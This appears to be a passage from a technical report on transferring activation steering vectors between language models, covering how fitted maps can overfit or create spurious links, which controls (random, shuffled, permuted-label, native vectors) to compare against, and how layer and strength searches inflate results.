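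Direct matching is vulnerable to spurious correlations because it uses any source feature that predicts the target's activations. The target's activations differ between pictures of cats and ships, so if every cat picture contains a red pixel and the source's activations encode it, a least-squares map will connect the pixel to the target's activations for cats. Review length can be a similar spurious predictor in a sentiment experiment, as the previous section described. Matching activations keeps the map from being optimized to produce unusual inputs that fool the target, but it doesn't remove correlations in the fitting data.

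As a remedy, Athanasiadis and colleagues propose fitting the map on artificial images. They make one for each training image by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the source represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. They then train the map to predict the target's responses to these artificial images. If the source registers only the coloured pixel, the artificial image will contain the pixel but no recognisable cat. The target then won't respond as it does to cats, so the map can't learn to connect the pixel with that response.

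Under this procedure, reliance on the unfamiliar pixels fell sharply, often almost to zero. In a related test, the source had learned to use the pixels and the target had not. Ordinary stitching indicated that the two networks were highly similar in their deep layers, but with the artificial images, agreement fell to chance.

They tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that no independent standard exists for how similar two networks are. The procedure would also be harder to apply to language models, because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. A researcher can get part of the benefit by fitting the map on texts in which the suspected cue and the concept vary independently, such as positive and negative reviews of equal length.

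### Why a flexible map can fit anything

The maps so far were linear or nearly so. Research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, shows most clearly what happens without that restriction. Researchers run the network on two inputs, take the part of one activation that supposedly holds a variable of the algorithm, and use it to replace the same part of the other activation. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network uses the variable. Since the variable may not occupy particular entries of the activation, they first train an invertible map that moves it to known entries, and they apply the inverse after the swap.

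Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this map, any algorithm for a task passes the test in any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
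- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Every input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation and look up the value that the algorithm would compute. Every output is produced by some activation, so the inverse map can send each swapped combination to an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore acts as a lookup table. Building it requires complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn it from limited data.

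The experiments show that training can find surprisingly good approximations. In one, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to distinguish cases where both pairs or neither pair matched from cases where only one did. The researchers tested whether the network used an algorithm that first checks each pair for equality. With orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), the test's accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, it was almost perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network with random weights. Accuracy for another algorithm, which copies the first vector and does the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that even their largest map was too small for this algorithm.

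The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The correct continuation of "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Swapping its value between sentences should switch the predicted name. With nonlinear maps, the test succeeded perfectly in untrained models of every size. It also succeeded, though less completely, in the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

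In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training progressed. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. That pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't give a formal reason for preferring them.

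They also fitted a map with one set of names and tested it with another, and its accuracy was low. The earlier successes were also on held-out sentences, but those sentences shared names with the training data. An ordinary held-out set can therefore miss memorisation that a test with new names would reveal.

Causal abstraction concerns one network and a hypothetical algorithm, so the theorem does not directly cover transfer between two language models. The causal abstraction maps were also trained using the network's outputs, so they are both flexible and task-trained. The lookup argument still applies to a flexible transfer map, because different texts almost always have different source activations. A large enough map can assign the right target activation to each text it was fitted on, regardless of what the source model has learned.

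Such a map may even succeed on new texts. An untrained transformer's activations still depend on which words it received. With enough fitting data, a flexible map could learn to extract those words and compute the target's activation from them, much as the first layers of a language model do. The held-out error would then be low even though most of the language processing happened in the map rather than in the untrained transformer.

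### Spurious links in linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents it from acting as a lookup table but doesn't rule out every spurious success. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in the model. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and moving along the other changes the output. The paper calls this combination a parasite feature.

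In a toy example, an activation has two numbers, (d, s). The first, d, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The model writes "is" if s is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both correctly take "is". If we copy d from the woman's activation into the man's, we get (1, −1), and the verb stays singular because gender has no effect on it.

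If we apply the invertible linear map (d, s) → (d, s − 2d) before the swap, the man's activation becomes (−1, 1) and the woman's becomes (1, −3). Copying the woman's first number into the man's activation gives (1, 1), which the inverse map turns into (1, 3). The model now writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map subtracts 2d from s.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever both directions exist, are not parallel, and separate the activations clearly enough. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they trained maps that rotate the activation and then apply a general linear transformation to only two of its coordinates. These maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. Rotations alone had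 a weaker effect.

The other main example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues involves a more plausible variable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a one. Searches using rotations had not found this variable. Searches using the slightly more flexible maps found a candidate, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The model can apparently add without the proposed carry variable. They note that models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the test is strong evidence but not proof.

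Real features also looked different from parasitic ones in a plot of the two dimensions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. For the gender example, the inputs separated along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one.

These experiments also stayed within one model, but a map between models can contain the same kind of link. If d is a source direction that separates the concept texts by any property, and s is a target direction that changes the answer, adding a multiple of sdᵀ to the map connects them. Each step of task-loss training adds terms of this form, gₖhₖᵀ. Direct matching on neutral text should not connect the two unless the properties are correlated in that text. The objective and the data together therefore protect a linear transfer experiment, and linearity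 alone is not enough.

### Testing a flexible or task-trained map

Researchers still have good reason to use flexible maps, because models may not encode every concept along a straight line. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, and by Engels and colleagues on language-model features that no single direction captures. If a linear map fails on such a concept, the cause may be the map rather than a difference between the models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues recommend more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check for parasitic links.

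The most informative check uses an untrained source model, which has the original's architecture and tokenizer but random weights. The researcher recomputes the source vector, refits the map and repeats the rest of the experiment, as in the previous section's test with random lists of numbers. She should also rescale the activations so that their typical size doesn't affect the fit.

Random lists can reveal only memorisation, but an untrained transformer shows how much the map and the target can achieve with the words alone. It retains information about words and their order, and its activations tend to be similar for texts with similar words. An untrained map can't replace the untrained transformer, because it contains no leak to detect.

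If the untrained source steers the target as well as the trained one does, the success is not evidence that the trained source represents the concept. Nor does it show that the trained source lacks the concept. Sentiment depends heavily on individual words, so an untrained source may do well on it even if the trained model has a good sentiment direction. The useful result is how much better the trained source steers than the untrained one, and the test is more sensitive with a concept that can't be identified from individual words.

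The researcher should measure the gap between the trained and untrained sources for maps of increasing capacity, such as a rotation, a ridge map, and neural networks with one, two and four layers. If the trained source does much better with simple maps but the untrained one catches up as the maps grow, the larger maps' success comes from the maps themselves. If the trained source stays ahead, and a moderately flexible map also improves its results, the concept may well have a nonlinear correspondence that the linear map missed.

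Held-out data should differ from the fitting data in whatever the map might have memorised. The names in the Pythia experiment show that new sentences may not be enough. For a sentiment map, the held-out reviews could be about different products and use different words of praise.

Matching activations is the safer default, even for a nonlinear map. A researcher who needs to train a map on task loss can fit a second map by direct matching on the same texts and compare the two. She should also check whether the mapped activations look like the target's own, by comparing vector lengths and by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the task-loss map steers much better than the matched one and the classifier separates its outputs easily, the extra effect probably comes from activations that the target would not produce by itself.

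## What to compare a transferred steering vector with

Once the map is ready, the researcher steers the target model with the transferred vector and measures the effect, such as a 13-point rise in how often the model says it doesn't know an answer. That rise means little by itself, because the model might have said so without steering, any vector applied at that strength might have had the same effect, or the target's own vector might produce a 44-point rise. She needs a separate comparison for each possibility.

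| Comparison | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Runs the target without a vector | The target behaves this way already |
| Random direction | Adds a random vector, matched in size or side effect | Any push has this effect |
| Random map | Multiplies the source vector by a matrix of random numbers | Any push has this effect |
| Shuffled map | Scrambles the pairs of source and target activations, then refits the map | Any vector from a fitted map has this effect |
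| Permuted labels | Reassigns the concept labels at random, then recomputes and maps the source vector | Any difference between two groups of these texts has this effect |
| Different concept | Maps another concept's vector with the same map | Any meaningful direction has this effect |
| Target-native vector | Computes the vector from the target's own activations | A small effect only means that the target is hard to steer |

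If the model samples its answers, two unsteered runs will differ, so steered and unsteered runs should use the same prompts and random seeds. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their unsteered run on 4,000 factual questions, the two runs agreed on at least 99.3% of them, so chance differences between runs can't explain shifts of many points.

A random map is little more useful as a comparison than a random direction, because a matrix of independent random numbers turns any source vector into a vector with a random direction. The researcher also has less control over that vector's length, a problem that may have affected Huang and colleagues' random maps.

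### Why beating a random vector is a low bar

In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose one direction controls the concept and the effect of a vector is proportional to its component along that direction. A random vector would then have about 1.6% of the effect of a perfect vector of the same length. A transferred vector with a cosine of only 0.1 would have 10% of that effect, which is more than practically every random vector would have.

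Beating a random vector shows only that the transferred vector isn't arbitrary. The mapping might still have removed 90% of its effect, or the vector might steer the model through a correlated trait, such as politeness, rather than the concept itself.

The transferred vector and the random vector also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. A vector computed from text and sent through a fitted map usually has large components along the high-variance directions, whereas a random vector is spread evenly over all directions.

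### Why random vectors are not neutral

Although random vectors are easy to beat, they do change what a model writes. If f is the measured outcome, r is a random unit vector and α is the strength, then for moderate pushes

f(h + αr) ≈ f(h) + α g·r + ½α² rᵀHr,

where g is the gradient of f and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaged over many random vectors, the term with g is zero, but a single vector can shift the outcome either way by chance. The term with H averages α² tr(H)/(2d), which needn't be zero and grows with the square of the strength. A strong push can therefore shift the outcome the same way on average, whichever random vector the researcher draws.

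Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* while steering a single model. As OLMo-3.1-32B wrote stories, they added a direction for "social" events, meaning changes in the relations between characters. They set the steering strength in multiples of the natural spread of activations along that direction. Each condition had 100 stories with matched seeds, and the control was one random vector of the same length, orthogonal to the social direction. At strength 16, the social direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 points, and the reversed direction lowered it by 24.4. At strength 32, the changes were +26.1 and −32.7 points. The random direction also lowered the share at both strengths.

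The steering results hint at this shift. If the effect depended only on the social direction, reversing the vector would reverse the effect exactly, and the two changes would average zero. At strength 16 they average −3.6 points, which suggests a loss that doesn't depend on the vector's sign. Part of this loss may come from the scoring, because a story without any events counts as zero, so any push that ruins the text lowers the score. The social direction still beat the random one for both the upward and downward pushes. But a study that compared only the downward push with no steering would have attributed some of the general loss to the social direction.

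The reversed vector is itself a control that takes little extra work. Half the difference between the effects of the original and reversed vectors, 20.7 points at strength 16, excludes whatever the two effects have in common. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, Jung and colleagues found that both directions lowered the share of social events at higher strengths and that much of the text degenerated, so a test of the downward direction alone would have looked like a success.

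Sadeghi and Becker found a similar effect when they steered models towards "unknown" to make them decline to answer factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples and never gave the right answer. A random vector with the same side effect as the native one turned 7% of LLaMA's uncertain errors into refusals, 9% of Qwen's and 1% of Gemma's. Among errors where a sample had contained the right answer, a random vector "corrected" 6, 6 and 9% in the three models, compared with 11, 3 and 3% for the native vector. These last figures come from only 33 to 71 questions per model, but they make it hard to argue that the native vector recovers facts. Almost any perturbation seems to change answers that were nearly tied.

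Random directions can steer surprisingly well when their strength is learned. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered four models on 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step arithmetic and refusal. With one fixed strength per task, random directions reached an average accuracy of 23 to 36%, depending on the model, compared with 51 to 74% for directions from a probe. They then let the strength depend on the activation h, as c·h plus a constant at every layer, and learned c and the constant from about ten example answers per task. Random directions now reached 47 to 72%, compared with 59 to 88% for the probe's directions, and were competitive on six of the 11 tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with learned strengths (72.4%) beat the probe's direction with a fixed strength (65.1%).

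The random directions contained no information about the tasks, so the improvement must have come from the learned strengths. A transfer experiment can go wrong in the same way if the researcher uses the target's answers to tune the strength of the transferred vector but not the random one. She should tune the same settings for both vectors.

She should also draw more than one random vector, because one draw doesn't show how much the effects of random vectors vary. If the transferred vector were just another random draw, it would have a one in 20 chance of beating all 19 others.

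### Matching by size and by side effect

The usual way to match two vectors is to give them the same length. This prevents a vector from doing better only because it is longer, but vectors of equal length can still disturb a model very differently. At the layer Sadeghi and Becker chose in each model, the typical length of an activation is about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Even then, a strength of 0.1 disturbed Gemma so much that they used 0.01 instead.

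Matching by side effect avoids this problem. They ran each model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compared its next-token probabilities with and without steering:

K = average over the sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p_steered).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For each model and concept, the budget was the KL divergence that the native mean difference produced at the reference strength (0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma), and all vectors were compared at that budget. The budgets were small, between 0.0012 and 0.0028 nats.

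No vector's K exactly equals the budget at any tested strength, so the effect at the budget is interpolated using √K. When steering is weak, K grows with the square of the strength, so √K is roughly proportional to the strength. Suppose a vector has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.0004 and 0.4 at K = 0.0016, and the budget is 0.0009. The square root of the budget is 0.03, which is halfway between the square roots of the two K values, 0.02 and 0.04, so the interpolated effect is 0.3.

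The two kinds of matching can give different results. Sadeghi and Becker could push the best probe direction 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference within the same budget, so a comparison at equal length would have put the probe at a disadvantage. Side-effect matching can also mislead, because K covers only one token after each neutral sentence, and a vector that barely changes those predictions may still disrupt the task prompts or a long answer. If a transferred vector beats random ones under only one kind of matching, the result depends on the matching, and the paper should report both comparisons.

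### Controls that resemble the transferred vector

A shuffled map is a harder control to beat than a random direction, because its output looks more like a real transferred vector. A least-squares or ridge map turns a source vector into a weighted sum of the target's centred activations, whatever pairs it is fitted on. Shuffling the pairs makes the weights meaningless, but the result still lies mostly along directions in which the target's activations vary. If the real map does better, its advantage comes from the pairing, though as explained earlier, that doesn't rule out leakage. The shuffled map may also produce a very short vector, so the researcher has to match its size or side effect to that of the real transferred vector before steering.

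A permuted-label control tests the source vector while keeping the map fixed. The researcher keeps the same texts, assigns the "positive" and "negative" labels at random, computes the mean difference and maps it as before. The resulting vectors reflect the texts' format, topics and typical variation, but not the concept. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution for the cosine between the mapped vector and the native one.

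The null distribution of cosines from permuted labels can be much wider than you might expect. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random directions have a cosine below about 0.026 with any given vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that the 95th percentile of the permuted-label null ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, because a few high-variance directions dominate every vector made from the same texts. Without the null, a cosine of 0.5 would look like strong agreement. They used the permuted vectors only for cosines. Steering with them would be a more direct test, since a direction can affect the output without resembling the native vector.

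Mapping a different concept's vector tests whether the effect is specific. For sentiment, a good choice is a vector for formal against casual writing. If it raises the odds of "great" over "terrible" as much as the sentiment vector does, the measure responds to many meaningful directions. It's best to include a closely related concept as well as a distant one, because the distant one is easier to beat. The researcher can also check which other concepts the transferred vector affects. For example, Jung and colleagues' social direction also changed the share of events that concern a character's inner life and the share that change the story's physical world.

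### Sadeghi and Becker's steering test

Sadeghi and Becker used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which give six ordered pairs of source and target. They made the neutral texts for their ridge maps from 8,000 Wikipedia sentences, using each once in full and once cut in half. They fitted the maps on 12,800 of the resulting 16,000 texts and used the other 3,200 to choose the penalty.

They computed the truthfulness vector from true and false answers to half the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. On the other half, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. They computed the sentiment vector from 1,000 Yelp reviews and measured its effect by the odds of positive against negative words on another 1,000 reviews. They measured both effects in the transfer ratio at the target's own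 side-effect budget.

| Source → target | Truthfulness ratio | Sentiment ratio | Map R², neutral text | Map R², truthfulness texts | Map R², sentiment texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
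| Gemma → Qwen | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The lowest ratio is 0.44, for LLaMA's truthfulness vector in Gemma. Gemma's own vector raises the margin by 0.56 nats, which makes the true answer about 1.75 times as likely relative to its strongest rival. LLaMA's vector raises it by about 0.25 nats, a factor of 1.28. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as a ratio of at least 0.8 and weak sharing as a ratio below 0.5. Two sentiment pairs show strong sharing, one truthfulness pair shows weak sharing, and the other nine fall in between. The twelve results aren't independent, because each model appears in eight of them.

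Errors in the map may explain some of the missing effect, because every map fits the concept texts less well than neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker anticipated this problem, so their rule was to conclude that two models share neither a probe nor a steering direction only if the map's R² on concept texts is at least 80% of its R² on neutral text. No pair meets that condition.

However, R² doesn't predict which pairs lose most. For truthfulness, LLaMA to Gemma has the best fit on the concept texts and the lowest ratio, while Gemma to Qwen has the worst fit and the highest ratio. This can happen because R² averages over everything that varies in the activations, and the concept may be a small part of that. Fitting maps on increasing amounts of neutral text would be more informative. If the ratio keeps rising, the map is still limiting the result.

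The result also depends on which native vector is used for comparison. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found directions between the best probe and the mean difference that steered better than the mean difference. In Qwen, one such direction had 1.56 times the mean difference's effect on held-out reviews. The vector transferred from LLaMA has 93% of the effect of Qwen's mean difference, but only about 60% of the effect of that better native direction. The fairest comparison for measuring transfer is with the native vector made by the same method, though other native vectors can have a larger effect on the target.

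Sadeghi and Becker don't report a random-direction result for these twelve combinations, so the ratios are measured from zero effect and include any effect that a push in an arbitrary direction would have. They did steer with vectors transferred by the wrong rule, the one for probes. These vectors were made from the same source vectors and neutral texts, but they had less effect than the correctly transferred ones in all twelve cases. The ones from Gemma had almost no effect, with ratios between −0.13 and 0.07. But for sentiment from LLaMA to Qwen, the wrong rule gave a ratio of 0.85, close to the right rule's 0.93, so this control provides little evidence about the pair with the highest ratio.

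### Measuring the ratio from a random push

For their third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker report the effects of random, native and transferred vectors on uncertain errors. The table shows the rise in refusals to answer, in percentage points. The last column is the ratio of the transferred effect to the native effect after subtracting the random effect from each, (transferred − random) / (native − random). This ratio isn't in their paper, and it is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded figures.

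| Source → target | Native | Random | Transferred | Share of native effect | Share of the gap above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 30 | 9 | 12 | 40% | 14% |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 18 | 1 | 10 | 57% | 53% |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 44 | 7 | 13 | 30% | 16% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 18 | 1 | 7 | 40% | 35% |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 44 | 7 | 14 | 32% | 19% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 30 | 9 | 24 | 79% | 71% |

Qwen's vector raises LLaMA's refusals by 13 points, which is 30% of the 44-point rise from LLaMA's native vector. But a random vector already adds 7 points, so the transferred vector covers only 6 of the 37 points between random and native, or 16%. The 16% is the figure to use for how much of the concept carried over, though someone who just wants LLaMA to refuse more often still gets the full 13 points.

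The choice of zero point also changes how the transfers rank. LLaMA to Qwen and Qwen to Gemma both have a ratio of 40%, but the ratios fall to 14% and 35% when measured from the random vector's effect. For LLaMA to Qwen, the advantage over the random vector is about four of Qwen's 123 uncertain errors, a gap that another random vector might have closed.

### Steering without pointing the native way

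In ten of Sadeghi and Becker's twelve combinations for truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred vector was closer to the native one than 95% of the permuted-label vectors were, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. The exceptions were the sentiment vectors transferred from LLaMA and Qwen to Gemma. Their cosines with Gemma's native vector were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than the permuted-label null, but they had 72% and 70% of the native vector's effect.

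For example, suppose each activation has three numbers and only the first affects sentiment. The native vector is (1, 2, 0) and the transferred one is (1, −1, 3). Their cosine is −1/(√5·√11), or −0.13, because their second numbers, which don't affect sentiment, have opposite signs. If we scale both vectors to length 1, their first numbers become 0.45 and 0.30, so the transferred vector has 67% of the native vector's effect on sentiment.

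Something similar probably happens in Gemma. Its native sentiment difference detects sentiment poorly, which suggests that most of its length lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker also compared versions of the vectors that give less weight to directions along which reviews of the same class vary. The cosines between these versions of the mapped and native vectors were positive, up to 0.50 for vectors mapped from LLaMA and 0.64 for those mapped from Qwen.

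These two cases affect the three claims from the start of this report differently. The claim that the vector is useful still holds, because the steering worked. A random control would strengthen it, and the "unknown" results include one for a similar case. In those results, Qwen's vector had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own but raised refusals by 7 points, compared with 1 point for a random vector.

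The map doesn't send the source's mean difference to the target's, so a study that relied on cosines would have recorded a failure. At most, the map matches the two models' concept directions in a weaker sense, by sending the source's vector to one that shares an effective component with Gemma's. The positive cosines support this reading, though Sadeghi and Becker call it only the probable explanation.

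If two nearly unrelated vectors in the same model can shift sentiment by similar amounts, similar shifts across two models don't support the claim that both models compute sentiment in the same way.

### Steering with single words

Murphy and Brostow tested transfer between language models on a larger scale, with 17 models from five families and 56 ordered pairs. Each of their steering vectors promotes a single word. They rotated the vectors for the 300 held-out words into the target model's activation space and added them to its activations while it processed held-out passages. They scaled all vectors to the same length, so the comparison controls for size.

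The transfer was almost perfect by the simplest measure, which is how often the vector makes its word the most likely next token. In late layers, the rotated vector succeeded in 97 to 99.5% of cases, depending on model size, compared with 95.2% for the native vector. It raised the word's log-probability by 17.6 nats, compared with 17.3. In middle layers, the success rates were 95.5% for the rotation, 91.7% for a ridge map and 98.2% for the native vector. Because all of these rates are above 90%, they can't show how much of the native vector's effect the transfer preserves.

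Their more demanding measure uses a steering vector's side effects on other words. A transferred "dog" vector should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and by amounts similar to those the native "dog" vector produces. For each steering vector, they recorded the shifts in 2,499 other words. From each shift they subtracted that word's average shift over all steering vectors and that vector's average shift over all words. A word that rises under any steering vector therefore contributes nothing, so the measure already includes a comparison with other concepts. They then computed the rank correlation between the adjusted shifts from the transferred and native vectors, which would be 1 if the two rankings were the same.

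| Vector | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | at most 0.00 | at most 0.00 |

The shuffled rotation shows that the words must be paired correctly, but not how much of the agreement comes from the layers between the steering point and the output. To measure this, Murphy and Brostow fitted a ridge map directly between the vectors each model uses to score its vocabulary, which leaves out those layers. This map reached 0.68 at both depths, so most of the late-layer agreement was already available from the output vectors. The comparison isn't exact, because they scored this map against the target's own output vector for the word. In an additional test on five larger models, the same kind of map fell to 0.44–0.48 in early layers, while ridge maps between the full steering vectors stayed at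 0.85–0.86. The internal layers thus matter most when many of them come after the steering point.

Test words can be related in meaning to fitting words even when they share no stems. If "puppy" was in the fitting set and "dog" is a test word, the rotation could place "dog" near the target's own vector for "puppy", and the shuffled control would not detect this. A harder baseline would steer with the target's own vector for the fitting word most similar to the test word. If the mapped vector for "dog" reproduces the side effects of the native "dog" vector better than the native "puppy" vector does, the map has transferred something specific to "dog".

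A transferred vector can look much stronger when compared with a shuffled control than when compared with the target model's own vector. Murphy and Brostow added a rotated word vector from a language model to an image classifier that had not been trained on text. The matching class gained 3.10 nats relative to the other classes, compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation, and the effect was positive in all 437 pairs of models. This is about a fiftyfold advantage over the shuffled rotation, but only 23% of the 13.5 nats gained with the classifier's own vector. Related classes also received about two thirds of the transferred vector's gain. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The evidence for some correspondence between the models is strong, but much of it concerns broad categories rather than individual classes.

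### When the native vector does not work

A transfer ratio divides the transferred vector's effect by the native vector's effect. Sadeghi and Becker report this ratio only if the 95% confidence interval of the native effect excludes zero. Without such a rule, a failed experiment can produce a high ratio. In Huang and colleagues' study, for example, Llama2's own vector for preferring immediate rewards should have raised the score but lowered it by 1.37 points, and the transferred vector lowered it by 1.60. The transfer ratio is 117%, although neither vector worked.

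A weak native effect can inflate the ratio of transferred to native effect, even if it has the right sign. Besides the mean difference, Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions close to the best truthfulness probe, which steer poorly. LLaMA's own version moved the answer margin by only 0.07 nats, while Gemma's version, carried into LLaMA, moved it by about 0.18. The ratio of about 2.6 makes Gemma's vector look far better than LLaMA's own. But the same transferred vector has only 56% of the effect of LLaMA's mean difference, which moves the margin by 0.33 nats.

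If the native vector fails, the researcher should first check why. The layer may be a poor place to steer. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, for example, the mean difference for truthfulness loses most of its effect in the upper layers. The strength may also be too low, or the prompts may leave the model no room to change its answer. If correcting these problems doesn't help, she can still report the transferred effect in its original units, next to the unsteered and random results. A transferred vector that works where every native one fails may be useful, but it needs more random and different-concept controls than usual, because no native effect shows that this concept can steer the target.

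## Choosing layers and steering strength before seeing the results

It is reasonable to try another layer if a vector steers badly at the first, but a researcher who tries many layers and reports only the best one will probably find a success, even if the vector has nothing to do with the concept. Two models with 32 layers each have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of a source layer and a target layer. Testing each pair at six steering strengths gives 6,144 possible experiments, and choosing between steering at the last prompt token and steering at every token doubles the number to 12,288. With three models, there are six ordered pairs of source and target, which brings the total to 73,728.

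### What chance alone produces

Suppose the test has 100 yes/no prompts, the target answers "yes" half the time, and steering changes answers at random without favouring either one. For a single pair of layers, the share of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. One pair has about a 3% chance of reaching 60%. Among 1,024 pairs, about 29 should reach it.

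The next table gives the expected score of the best pair if all pairs are independent and none has a real effect. It uses the normal approximation.

| Number of pairs tried | Best result, in standard deviations | Points above the true rate, 100 prompts | Points above the true rate, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
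| 6,144 | 3.73 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

With the best of 1,024 useless pairs, the target would therefore output "yes" about 66% of the time. Cutting the search to 100 pairs removes less than 4 points of this error, while using ten times as many prompts removes 11.

These figures are upper bounds, because results at neighbouring layers are correlated. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a vector tends to have similar effects at layers 14 and 15. If the 1,024 pairs were equivalent to 30 independent ones, the best score would be about 10 points too high instead of 16. If the vector is too weak to change any answer, every pair gets the same score, and choosing the best one doesn't inflate the result.

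Testing on new prompts exposes this kind of luck, but a search can also find a vector that does change the answers, for a reason unrelated to the concept. As the previous section explained, a single random vector can push a model slightly towards one answer. If these effects had a standard deviation of 4 points across 1,024 independent layer pairs, the largest would be about 13 points, and it would still appear however many new prompts were tested. Detecting this problem requires a control that goes through the same search.

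### How much the layer matters

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, report an extreme case. They mapped one model's activations into another model's space and chose words using the second model's output head, the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each word. To see how depth affects this, they fitted ridge maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at matched depths, using about 1.55 million pairs of token activations from 4,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They tested each map on 100 other MMLU questions.

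| Depth | Qwen layer → Llama layer | Accuracy | Llama layer → Qwen layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1/4 | 7 → 8 | 0% | 8 → 7 | 0% |
| About 1/2 | 14 → 16 | 0% | 16 → 14 | 0% |
| About 3/4 | 21 → 24 | 0% | 24 → 21 | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 27 → 31 | 67% | 31 → 27 | 0% |
| Last layer | 28 → 32 | 70% | 32 → 28 | 58% |
| After the final normalisation | – | 70% | – | 58% |

Gorbett and Jana call this "effectively a step function in depth". They conclude that the two models represent their output in matching ways and that the result is not evidence of shared reasoning. Their baseline scores support this reading. Llama alone answers 58% of the questions correctly and Qwen alone 70%. The hybrid of Qwen's layers and Llama's output head is as accurate as Qwen, because Qwen's layers work out the answer and Llama's output head only converts it to a letter.

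The 0% scores are harder to interpret. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, but the hybrids produced fragments of rare words instead of answer letters. If the mapped activations went straight to the output head, as the description suggests, they skipped the target's remaining layers. The target's own middle-layer activations might have failed the same way, but the sweep doesn't include them for comparison.

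Gorbett and Jana also say that the middle-layer maps fit their training pairs to machine precision. A linear map with 3,584 or 4,096 inputs can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs exactly, so the reported precision probably shows only that the software solved the regression equations accurately.

Chen and colleagues mapped activations from the middle of GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium and ran the larger model's remaining layers. The average prediction error was 3.08 nats per token, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. So the middle layers of two models can match well enough for one model to continue the other's computation, at least within one model family.

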